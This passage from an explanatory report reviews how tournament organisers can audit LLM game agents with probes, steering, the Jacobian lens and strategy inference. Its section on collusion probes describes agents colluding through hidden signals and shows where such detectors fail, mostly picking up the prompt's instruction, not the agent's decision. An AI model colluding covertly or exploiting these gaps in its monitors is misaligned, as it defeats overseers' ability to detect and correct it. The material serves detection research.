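where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe has weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 0.1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.0, which $\sigma$ converts to 88%.

Researchers find the weights by training the probe on cases where they know the answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) generated 4,000 matrix games in which an opponent played action A with a fixed probability that the model was not told. In each prompt, they gave the model the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history and asked for the next action. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. They left the language model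 unchanged and trained the probe on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose the layer and other settings, and tested it on the remaining 800. The separate test is needed because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training games.

To obtain the verbal belief, they gave the model the same history and asked it for the opponent's probabilities.

### Internal and verbal beliefs in three games

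Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on the matrix games, a simplified poker and The Chameleon. In the poker game, three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The Chameleon is a party game in which everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is.

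| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays A | Internal |
| Matrix games, before the first round | The Nash equilibrium | Internal |
| Simplified poker | An opponent's card | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal |

A cruder method explains the exception. Secret words have no natural order and change from game to game, so the researchers did not train a probe for them. Instead, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word.

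The other four results suggest that a model's answers can reveal less than the model has computed. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the model answered without such training. If a model always overstated the opponent's chance of playing A by ten percentage points, a probe could learn to correct the error, but the model's stated estimate would still be wrong.

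A probe might also do the inference itself, using facts that the model merely copied from the prompt. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the facts in the prompt, without the model. This predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting. But it was no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or identifying which of two types the opponent was, and the probe did clearly better on both. The model must therefore have done some of the calculation for those two facts.

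The models also had to state their beliefs immediately, without writing any reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test when the researchers let them reason first, so some of the gap between internal and verbal beliefs probably comes from how the researchers asked.

Internal beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. In the simplest test, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one that plays A 28% of the time and another that plays it 63% of the time, and the model had to match the history to one of them. Probes on the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of games. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It did not recover when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the strategies from them. The accuracy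 of a more complex probe fell in the same way, so the simplicity of the linear probe does not explain the drop.

The models still chose well in the hardest version. When the researchers included the payoffs in all three versions, Llama picked the best response to the opponent's true type in 94% of the hardest games and Qwen in 86%, both more often than in the easiest games. The models may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without working out the type. An auditor's failure to find a belief about the opponent's type therefore doesn't show that the agent was guessing.

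By round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest for the probes to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. The model may therefore give too little weight to the middle of a match, but ease of recovery is only indirect evidence of this. A direct test would change one early, middle or late move and compare the effects on the model's next action.

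### Measuring how beliefs change with evidence

Adaptive agents have to revise their beliefs as they play. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision when the possible types of opponent are known. Suppose one type plays A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent considers them equally likely. If the opponent plays A, the probability of the first type should rise to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 67\%$$

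Sobotka and colleagues measure revisions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two types. On this scale, the correct change depends only on the new evidence, and here it is ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. A model that moves from 50% to 60% changes its log-odds by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, which is 0.58 of the correct amount.

Their main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the actual and the correct changes across many games. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and a value of 0 means they have no linear relation. The coefficient doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size, so a model that always made half the correct change would still score 1. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line that relates actual changes to correct ones, which would be 0.5 for that model.

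In the first rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than verbal ones, and Llama's belief changes were about the right size. The coherence of internal beliefs then fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The slope fell too, so the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Verbal beliefs also became less coherent, but more slowly, including those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

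This decline may matter less for play than it seems. In the example above, after eight As and two Bs, the correct belief in the first type is 96.6%. Another A should raise it to 98.3%. That step is as large in log-odds as one from 50% to 67%, but it would rarely change the best action. None of the opponents in these matrix games changed strategy, but the underreaction would be more harmful against one that did so mid-match, because the agent would be slow to abandon its earlier view.

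### Steering: changing the belief to see whether the action changes

A successful probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. In the earlier tiny model, with activations of 1.2 and −0.5, an $\alpha$ of −1 changes them to −0.8 and −1.5. The probe's sum becomes −1.6 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −3.0, and its estimate drops from 88% to 5%. This drop follows from the formula, so we still need to test whether the model acts differently.

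Sobotka and colleagues first recorded how the models played when the opponent actually had a different strategy. They then steered the models towards believing in that strategy, without changing the prompt, and checked whether the action probabilities moved closer to the recorded ones. In the matrix games they did so in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss towards believing that an opponent held a higher card had almost no effect. In The Chameleon, steering towards a different secret word did not work for any model, which is not surprising because the steering direction for secret words came from the cruder method described above.

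The matrix-game result supports a causal link between the internal belief and the action, but the link looks weak. The models may use an accurate belief poorly, or the belief may be spread across many directions in the activations, with the probe's weights capturing only one. Steering cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers argue that in either case the model fails to use accurate information that is readily available to it.

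They also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, which changed the models' choices far more than leaving it implicit but did not consistently raise the models' payoffs. The prompts of the poker agents that Wang and colleagues studied contained profiles of the agents' opponents, and an agent that responded to these profiles would not necessarily have played better if they had been more accurate.

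### What the decoded beliefs were worth

The researchers then calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of 1,000 matrix games if they had played a best response to their own internal beliefs. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34, and a best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.

These figures point to a serious weakness in the models' play, but much of it may have little connection to their beliefs about their opponents. One of the published prompts offers the model 4.2 or 4.4 points for action A, depending on what the opponent does, and 9.6 or 7.9 points for action B. B is better whatever the model expects the opponent to do. With random payoffs like these, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in about half of all games. A model that chooses the wrong action in such a game has failed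 to compare the payoffs, and a more accurate belief about the opponent would not have helped.

The 95% also includes gains of any size. A best response always picks one action, so it earns more on average than a model that picks the same action 99% of the time. The scores out of 100 are therefore more informative. For the histories in the prompts, the researchers generated both players' moves at random from fixed probabilities and told the model that one set was its own, so a model might behave differently in a match it has played from the start.

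One cause of the poor choices was Llama's preference for the option labeled A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. It still preferred A when B was listed first. An agent with this bias could give a sensible argument about its opponent to justify a choice that depended partly on the label. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced the bias, and models that reasoned before answering mostly lacked it.

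Organisers who use commercial models can run the payoff test without access to activations by asking the model for its belief and computing the best response to it. For GPT-5.4 mini, playing that best response would have increased the expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Newer models may have largely closed the gap between their stated beliefs and their actions in the simplest games, though it reappears in slightly more complex ones.

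### Following a belief through a reasoning trace

Sobotka and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at a single moment just before the action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examined how a belief develops while a model reasons, using 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five opponents. One opponent always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. The other two are Tit-for-Tat and Grim, which cooperates until the model defects once and then always defects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 30 rounds per game and saw the ten most recent rounds each time.

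The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about its own next action. They recorded the probability the model gave each option. These probabilities are verbal beliefs because they come from the model's answers, but they change gradually and show shifts that may not appear in the text.

| Opponent | Correctly identified, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before and after reasoning | Belief settled (median point in the trace) |
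|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 | 40% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 | 29% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 | 88% |

The model's belief typically settled before its action, which settled at a median of 98% of the way through the reasoning trace. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the belief settled at around the 34th sentence of the model's reasoning in round 14. The probability of defecting, which is the best response to such an opponent, rose sharply within about five sentences. Across all 250 games, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. One would expect this order if the belief guides the action, but a statistical pattern cannot prove that it does.

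The timing differs in Okcu and colleagues' grid game, where the agent's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the trace. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the second half of a trace only justifies a move already chosen, and has to measure when the preferred move stops changing for each model and game.

The table also shows that the model can choose well without a correct belief about its opponent. It identified the random opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best action, defecting, a probability of 0.87. The model also tended to defect when it was uncertain.

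### Which sentences mattered

The same study tested the traces by removing one sentence at a time and measuring how much this changed the probabilities of the words in each later sentence. Because neighbouring sentences always affect each other more than distant ones, the study compared each effect with the average for sentences the same distance apart, and counted two sentences as linked only if the effect was at least eight times that average. In the round described above, removing an early remark that the opponent had cooperated "in almost all rounds" affected the later sentences in which the belief settled.

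In most traces, the agent reviewed the history, formed and checked a view of the opponent, and calculated payoffs. Against the two easiest opponents, about 31% of the sentences were about identifying the opponent's strategy. Against the others, the share was half that, and by the later rounds about half of the text was backtracking and repetition of the history. Sorting sentences this way could help an entrant find where an agent's reasoning gets stuck. As in Mendi and Bent's tests, however, a comparison with neutral filler would help separate the effect of a sentence's content from the disturbance of removing it.

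### Correct identifications that the model abandoned

Tit-for-Tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model's choices worse. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had given the right answer earlier in the trace. In round 10 of one game, it was almost certain that its opponent was Tit-for-Tat from about the 50th sentence to the 67th. It then re-examined one of its own earlier defections, rejected that idea within a few sentences, and became more likely to defect.

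The percentage probably overstates how often the model discarded real knowledge. Its belief could change sharply from one sentence to the next, and with only five options it would sometimes be right by chance. The evidence could also be ambiguous, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, the history shown to the model looks exactly as it would against an opponent that always defects.

But uncertainty did not justify continued defection either. With the payoffs used earlier and a 70% chance of another round, always defecting earns an average of 3.33 points. Cooperating from now on earns an average of 7 if the opponent is playing Tit-for-Tat. If the opponent always defects, the model can cooperate twice, see no response and go back to defecting, which earns an average of 1.7 points less than defecting throughout. So cooperating is worth trying if the model thinks there is at least a 32%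 chance of Tit-for-Tat. An entrant reviewing these games would want to know whether the agent considered testing its opponent, as well as whether it named the right strategy.

The traces also showed less confusion in later rounds, whether or not the model's view was correct. An adaptive agent that becomes more confident only because the match has gone on longer is likely to miss a change in its opponent's strategy.

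### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only detect something researchers have chosen in advance. The trace study also used a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write.

The last step in a language model uses a table of weights, $W_U$, to turn the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this table directly to an earlier layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this assumes the earlier layer represents concepts in the same way as the final one, and that the results are unreliable in early layers. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to translate the earlier layer's activations in the way that best predicts the model's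 final output. It therefore tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps in between.

The Jacobian lens measures cause and effect. For each layer $\ell$, researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each activation would change each activation in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average the results over many positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

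If increasing one activation at layer 24 by 0.1 increases a certain final activation by 0.2 on average, the corresponding entry in $J_{24}$ is 2. The lens multiplies the activations by $J_\ell$, rescales them and applies $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the averaging separates the model's general tendency to express something from the effects of one context. The averaging also makes the lens an approximation, because the true effect of an activation depends on the prompt. The lens lists single tokens, so it can show a concept like Tit-for-Tat only in fragments, such as "tit" or "tat".

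In round 17 of a game against Tit-for-Tat, the lens listed "exploit" 605 tokens before the word appeared in the trace, while the model was still going through the history. The model later wrote that the opponent might be trying to exploit its behaviour, and defected.

Across all 250 games, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* grouped the most common words into seven families and checked how often a family appeared in the lens but never in that round's trace. This happened in 96.9% of rounds for words about being a victim, such as "vulnerable" and "sucker", 73.9% for words about exploitation and 70.6% for words about punishment. It happened in only 2.4% of rounds for words about reciprocity, because the agents usually discussed reciprocity openly in their traces.

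These rates depend on a generous way of counting. The researchers recorded the top 20 words at every token, so a trace of 2,000 tokens would yield 40,000 candidates. They also chose the word families after seeing which words were common. But the frequency of the words varied with the opponent, so they were not just noise. Words about exploitation appeared in 25% of trace sections against the random opponent and in 14% against the one that always defected. Words about punishment were more common against Tit-for-Tat and Grim, which can retaliate, than against opponents that always make the same move.

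The lens can therefore suggest what a trace has left out, but it has not shown that a fear of exploitation caused the defections. The paper proposes suppressing these concepts at the point where the belief settles, to see whether the model then plays differently. Until someone runs that test, an auditor could use the lens to choose which questions to ask the agent or which messages in the prompt to vary.

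### What a probe measures

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from finding information inside a model. A good example is probes for collusion, which address the problem that colluding agents may leave no written evidence. The first results from these probes were almost perfect.

Researchers usually report such results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two colluding agents scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest agents scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The colluder has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one colluder and one honest agent, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every colluder above every honest agent gives 1.

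In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees and then applied them to a blackjack game in which some agents passed each other hidden signals. The best method for each of four open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The researchers had instructed the colluding agents to collude, and the probes worked only partially on collusion that arose without instructions.

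Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason. They ran committees of three to eight agents and privately instructed some of them to push the group towards the wrong option. They then added agents with the same instruction and a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained, as before, on colluders and honest agents could not distinguish colluders from refusers (0.46). It had learned to recognise agents with a secret instruction, whether or not they followed it.

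A new probe, trained with refusers among the negative cases, separated the two groups perfectly (1.00). But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the score fell to 0.61. Most of the signal had come from the prompt text. On a second task and two other models, the equivalent scores were between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction did not account for all of the signal.

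Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the activations also contain the agent's decision by giving agents identical prompts and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices could not rely on the instruction, since every agent had received it. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. The decision is therefore partly readable, but not well enough for a reliable alarm. The best version caught 45% of attempts with the instruction in place and a limit of one false alarm per 100 episodes without collusion. If 10 of 1,000 committees colluded, it would catch four or five and wrongly flag about ten others.

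In steering experiments, removing the first retrained probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced their success rate from 41% to 26%, whereas it was 43% after removing a random direction. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model seems to use the information in this direction when it colludes, but that information alone does not produce collusion.

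A probe can also detect an action that the log already records. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined agents that promised to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The game software reversed 10% of actions at random, so an agent could break its promise deliberately or by accident. A probe distinguished the two perfectly, scoring 1.00 compared with 0.76 for a classifier that had only facts from the prompt. But the probe used activations from when the model declared its intended action, before any reversal, so it may have detected only whether the model was declaring "cooperate" or "defect". The perfect score is also based on few accidents, only 25 of the 1,261 cases. To show that an agent planned to break its promise, a probe would have to detect the intention while the agent was writing the promise.

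The following checks, most of which come from these studies, can help an organiser decide what a probe has found.

| What the probe may be picking up | How to check |
|---|---|
| Facts copied from the prompt | Train an equally simple predictor on those facts alone |
| An instruction | Include agents that received it and refused, and test again without it |
| The result of the game | Use activations from before the result |
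| An action the model is about to declare | Use activations from an earlier moment |
| The wording of a prompt | Test on prompts with different wording |
| Information that the model does not use | Steer the model, and compare the effect with that of a random direction |

### Where organisers can use these methods

Probes, steering and the Jacobian lens need access to the model's activations, which the main commercial providers do not offer. In most current tournaments, an outside organiser could therefore probe only the open-weight entrants. Publishing the results could be unfair, since the other entrants would not be examined in a comparable way.

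The models in these studies are also small by current standards. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and most have between 12 and 32 billion. Sobotka and colleagues found similar patterns in several versions of Qwen3, but the commercial models they tested without probes showed smaller gaps in simple games, especially when allowed to reason first. The weak link between belief and action may therefore not hold for the strongest agents.

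A probe trained in one setting may need adjusting in another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee decisions to code reviews, it still ranked agents well, but a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. Moving from code reviews to committee decisions gave 4%. An agent that trains further during a competition creates the same difficulty, because its weights change after the probe is trained. An organiser would have to retest the probe after each round of training.

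The hardest requirement to meet is having known correct answers to train the probe on. Poker provides them because the organiser knows every card. In matrix games, researchers can create them by writing the opponent's strategy themselves. When two LLM agents adapt to each other, it may be impossible to know either one's strategy at a given moment, which would leave the probe with no correct answer to learn. An organiser could train a probe on matches against scripted opponents and then apply it to matches between adaptive agents, but would have no direct way to check its readings in those matches.

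Every log contains the opponent's next move, so a probe could learn to predict it from the agent's activations. The probe would show how much the activations reveal about that move, but not whether the agent itself expected it. The organiser could investigate that by steering the agent towards expecting a different move.

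## Working out a strategy from play and following how it changes

An organiser usually cannot probe a commercial model and may see only a summary of its reasoning, but always has a full list of its moves. The moves can rule out many explanations of an agent's play, whatever the agent wrote about it. They can also show when the play changed, although finding the cause usually takes an experiment.

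### Comparing moves with known strategies

Strategy recognition starts with a list of candidate strategies and calculates how likely each one is to produce the observed moves. Here is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Opponent | C C D C D D C C D C |
| Agent | C C C D C D D C C D |
| What Tit-for-Tat would play | C C C D C D D C C D |

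Suppose the candidate strategies are Tit-for-Tat, always cooperating, always defecting and tossing a coin, all equally likely at the start. If an agent that follows a rule makes the wrong move by mistake 5% of the time, each move that fits the rule has a probability of 0.95 and each move that breaks it has a probability of 0.05.

| Strategy | Moves that fit | Probability of these ten moves | Probability of the strategy |
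|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 10 | $0.95^{10} = 0.599$ | 99.8% |
| Coin toss | – | $0.5^{10} = 0.00098$ | 0.2% |
| Always cooperate | 6 | $0.95^6 \times 0.05^4 = 0.0000046$ | below 0.001% |
| Always defect | 4 | $0.95^4 \times 0.05^6 = 0.00000001$ | below 0.001% |

The last column divides each probability by the sum of all four. The 99.8% holds only for this list of candidates. An agent that plays Tit-for-Tat but always defects in the last round would have made the same ten moves, because Tit-for-Tat also defects in round 10. If that strategy were on the list, it and Tit-for-Tat would each get about 50%.

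The result also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always cooperates, Tit-for-Tat and always cooperating produce the same moves. If the agent cooperates for ten rounds, each strategy has a probability of about 50%, and a thousand more rounds would not change that. An organiser who controls the opponent can make it defect once, much like forcing one pricing agent to undercut the others. If the agent still cooperates in the next round, always cooperating becomes 19 times as likely as Tit-for-Tat (0.95 / 0.05), which gives it a probability of 95%.

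### Strategy labels for LLM agents

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to identify a player's strategy from the moves in a game. They generated games using four strategies: Tit-for-Tat, always cooperate, always defect and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the rounds in order, was right about 94% of the time when 5% of the moves were errors. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between LLM agents and kept only the games in which its confidence was above 90% for both players.

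Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common strategy for GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often used Always Cooperate (31.7%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of Always Defect (10.2%). Mistral Large had the most even mix, with 29.9% Tit-for-Tat, 26.1% Always Cooperate, 24.3% Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and 19.7% Always Defect.

Mistral's mix may reflect its games more than its strategy. When several strategies fitted a game, the researchers counted all of them. A game in which both players cooperate throughout fits Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift equally well, so an agent that played only such games would appear to use each a third of the time.

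The paper also contradicts itself. Its conclusion says that Llama often used the strategy of always defecting, but Win-Stay-Lose-Shift had by far the largest share in the paper's results. The main text links Arabic and Vietnamese prompts with defection and English prompts with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, but according to the appendix, English produced the most defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. An organiser should not rely on the language findings until someone resolves this discrepancy.

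A label can also hide a model's misunderstanding of the scoring. The scores in these games were penalties, and each player received 2 if both chose option B and 6 if both chose option A. A model that mistook penalties for rewards would see A as the cooperative choice, and the classifier would record its attempts to cooperate as defections. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a related experiment, tried to maximise its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small.

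*RevengeBench* (2026) tries to reconstruct a player's program from its behaviour rather than relying on a fixed list of strategies. To test whether the reconstruction is useful, it gives a coding agent five rounds to develop a program that beats the player. The agent receives the rules alone, the rules and the reconstructed program, or the player's real program. If the reconstruction helps as much as the real program, it has captured what an opponent needs to know, even if the code looks different.

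### Estimating how deeply an agent reasons about its opponent

A game played only once has no sequence of moves to match, so researchers can instead fit a model of reasoning depth. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33.3, and a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2.

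In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated the depth of 22 LLMs in 13 games whose payoffs fit in a table. Each LLM made 30 separate choices in each game. In the fitted model, a level-$k$ player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p_k(a) = \frac{e^{\gamma k U_k(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\gamma k U_k(a')}}$$

where $U_k(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against a mix of lower-level players, and $\gamma$ measures how reliably the player picks the better option. A second number, $\tau$, is the average level. The researchers looked for the $\tau$ and $\gamma$ that made the 30 choices most likely.

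In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 against a level-0 player and defecting earns 3. With $\gamma = 1$, a level-1 player therefore defects with probability $e^3 / (e^3 + e^{1.5})$, or 82%.

The estimated depth varied greatly between games. OpenAI's o1 had a depth of 4.74 in the basic competitive game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but only 0.14 in the basic game that mixes private and shared interests. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the mixed one. A depth fitted to one game predicts how often the model will choose each action in that game, but poorly predicts how it will play a different one.

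A low depth score can also have more than one cause. Every level above 0 favours defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that always cooperates on purpose gets a depth of zero, the same as one that chooses at random. Jia and colleagues use this game as their example of mixed interests, so o1's low score there could mean that it often cooperated, not that it reasoned less.

The researchers also classified the reasoning traces of three models without knowing which model had written each one. They found that o1 nearly always picked the action with the best worst case, and used this to explain both its strength in competitive games and its weakness elsewhere. But this rule doesn't explain the low score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the worst case is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so an agent following the rule would defect and get a high depth.

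High depth scores also need careful interpretation. Five models had the same depth, 4.225, in one game, probably because each made the same choice in all 30 trials. When every choice matches the predicted one, increasing the depth always improves the fit, so the estimate mainly reflects where the calculation stopped.

A low depth may also reflect what an agent expects of its opponent. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that LLMs can give the best response at any chosen depth when researchers specify what to expect from the other players. An agent that expects random guesses should pick 33.3 in the number game, even if it could reason through more steps.

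### Reasoning depth over several rounds

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether reasoning depth changes during a game, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the number game, the largest model picked 44.44 at every temperature setting. This guess falls between level 0 and level 1 on the usual scale, but it is also two steps down from 100 (100 × ⅔ × ⅔). The level an analyst assigns to it therefore depends on where they assume the reasoning started.

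Teo also ran a ten-round Public Goods game in groups of four. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the fund returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Human contributions in the comparison study fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average. But when Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, roughly as people do. Teo concludes that the models can respond to a stated belief but do not update their beliefs during the game.

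The rising contributions are weak evidence for this. Suppose every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average the others gave in the last round. If they all start at 10, each gives 4 + 6 = 10 again, and if they all start at the same lower amount, their contributions rise towards 10. In both cases the agents respond to one another in every round, but their contributions never fall.

The last round is more informative. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting, although nobody could reward or punish it afterwards. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game but not to which round it was playing. As Teo notes, another benchmark found that more capable models defect in the last round, so this result may not apply to current agents.

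### A model of fairness in Cournot competition

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the total determines the price. In the version that Yao and colleagues ran, each unit was worth 15 to an agent and cost an amount equal to the total quantity chosen. If the two agents choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, agent 1's payoff is $x_1(15 - x_1 - x_2)$. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1, the best joint result.

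Gemini agents started at 5 and moved to 3.75 within five rounds. To describe this, the researchers assumed that an agent maximises

$$V_1 = \pi_1 + \theta\pi_2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two payoffs, $\theta$ is the weight the agent gives to its rival's payoff, and $\gamma$ is its dislike of unequal quantities. Here $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the $\gamma$ in the depth model. The best quantity satisfies

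$$15 - 2x_1 - x_2 - \theta x_2 - \gamma(x_1 - x_2) = 0$$

With $\gamma = 0$, each pair of quantities gives a value for $\theta$.

| Round | Agent 1's quantity | Rival's quantity used in the fit | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.00 |

Agent 1's quantity did not change after round 3, and $\theta$ doubled only because the rival's quantity fell. Yao and colleagues interpret the rise in $\theta$ as growing trust, but an agent that had simply decided to choose 3.75 would produce the same figures.

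The researchers then forced the rival to choose 5.625 in round 6. Agent 1 chose 5, above its best response of about 4.69, which lowered both its own payoff and its rival's. The researchers attribute this to a loss of trust ($\theta = 0$) combined with punishment of the inequality ($\gamma = 1$). But a single quantity cannot determine two weights. Mild spite ($\theta = -0.11$ and $\gamma = 0$) fits equally well, and 5 is also the equilibrium quantity the agent had started with.

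When the rival cut its quantity to 2.5, Agent 1 returned to 3.75. The paper reports $\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ for this round, but its equation gives a quantity of 5 for those weights.

The paper's rule for how $\theta$ changes has a similar problem. It is based on the agents' reasoning traces as well as their moves, and it limits $\theta$ to the share of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, $\theta$ could be at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the fitted values were 1.0 and 0.6. The rule correctly predicts that cooperation fades towards the end but gets the size of the effect wrong. A fairer test would fit the weights to some matches and use them to predict the quantities in others.

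Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when agents saw only the total quantity. The total is enough to calculate an agent's own payoff, so Yao and colleagues take the breakdown as evidence of a concern for fairness. But an agent that sees only the total can't tell which rival stopped cooperating, which would make cooperation harder to sustain even among purely selfish players. The sample prompt for their bidding game also told agents to match low bids and punish exploitation, so agents that did so may have been following instructions.

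### Finding the round in which play changed

An analyst who assigns one strategy to a whole match can miss a change partway through. The analyst can check for a change by comparing how well the log fits a single strategy throughout with how well it fits a switch at each possible round.

Suppose an agent cooperates with a cooperative rival for ten rounds of a 20-round match and then defects. Before the match, the analyst puts the chance of a switch to always defecting at 10%, spread evenly over rounds 2 to 20. With an error rate of 5%, one defection in round 11 raises the probability that the agent switched in that round to only about 10%. A mistake is more likely, so an organiser who asks for an explanation at this point may be asking about a mistake. A second consecutive defection raises the probability of a switch in round 11 to about 62%, and a third raises it to 88%.

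Some changes in strategy are gradual and have no single starting point, such as the falling rates of promise-breaking in the Public Goods game. Others can stay hidden for a while. If an agent switches from Tit-for-Tat to always defecting while its rival is defecting, the switch shows only after the rival cooperates again, because both strategies defect until then.

The organiser then compares the agent's notes or code from just before and just after the change. A new note may have caused the change, but the organiser still has to test this by giving the agent the same situation many times with the old notes and with the new ones. Madmoun and Lahlou did something similar when they replaced the lessons in their agents' prompts with bland advice.

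### Checking the reason for a change in CodeClash

CodeClash suits this kind of comparison because its models keep no memory between rounds except what they write into their own files, so everything an agent carries forward is open to inspection. Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments with eight models in six games.

OpenAI's o3 typically added or removed 51 lines per round, while Qwen3-Coder and the two Claude Sonnet models usually changed more than 400. The size of the edits had no clear relation to success. The files were not always useful as a record of reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used about 18 of them again.

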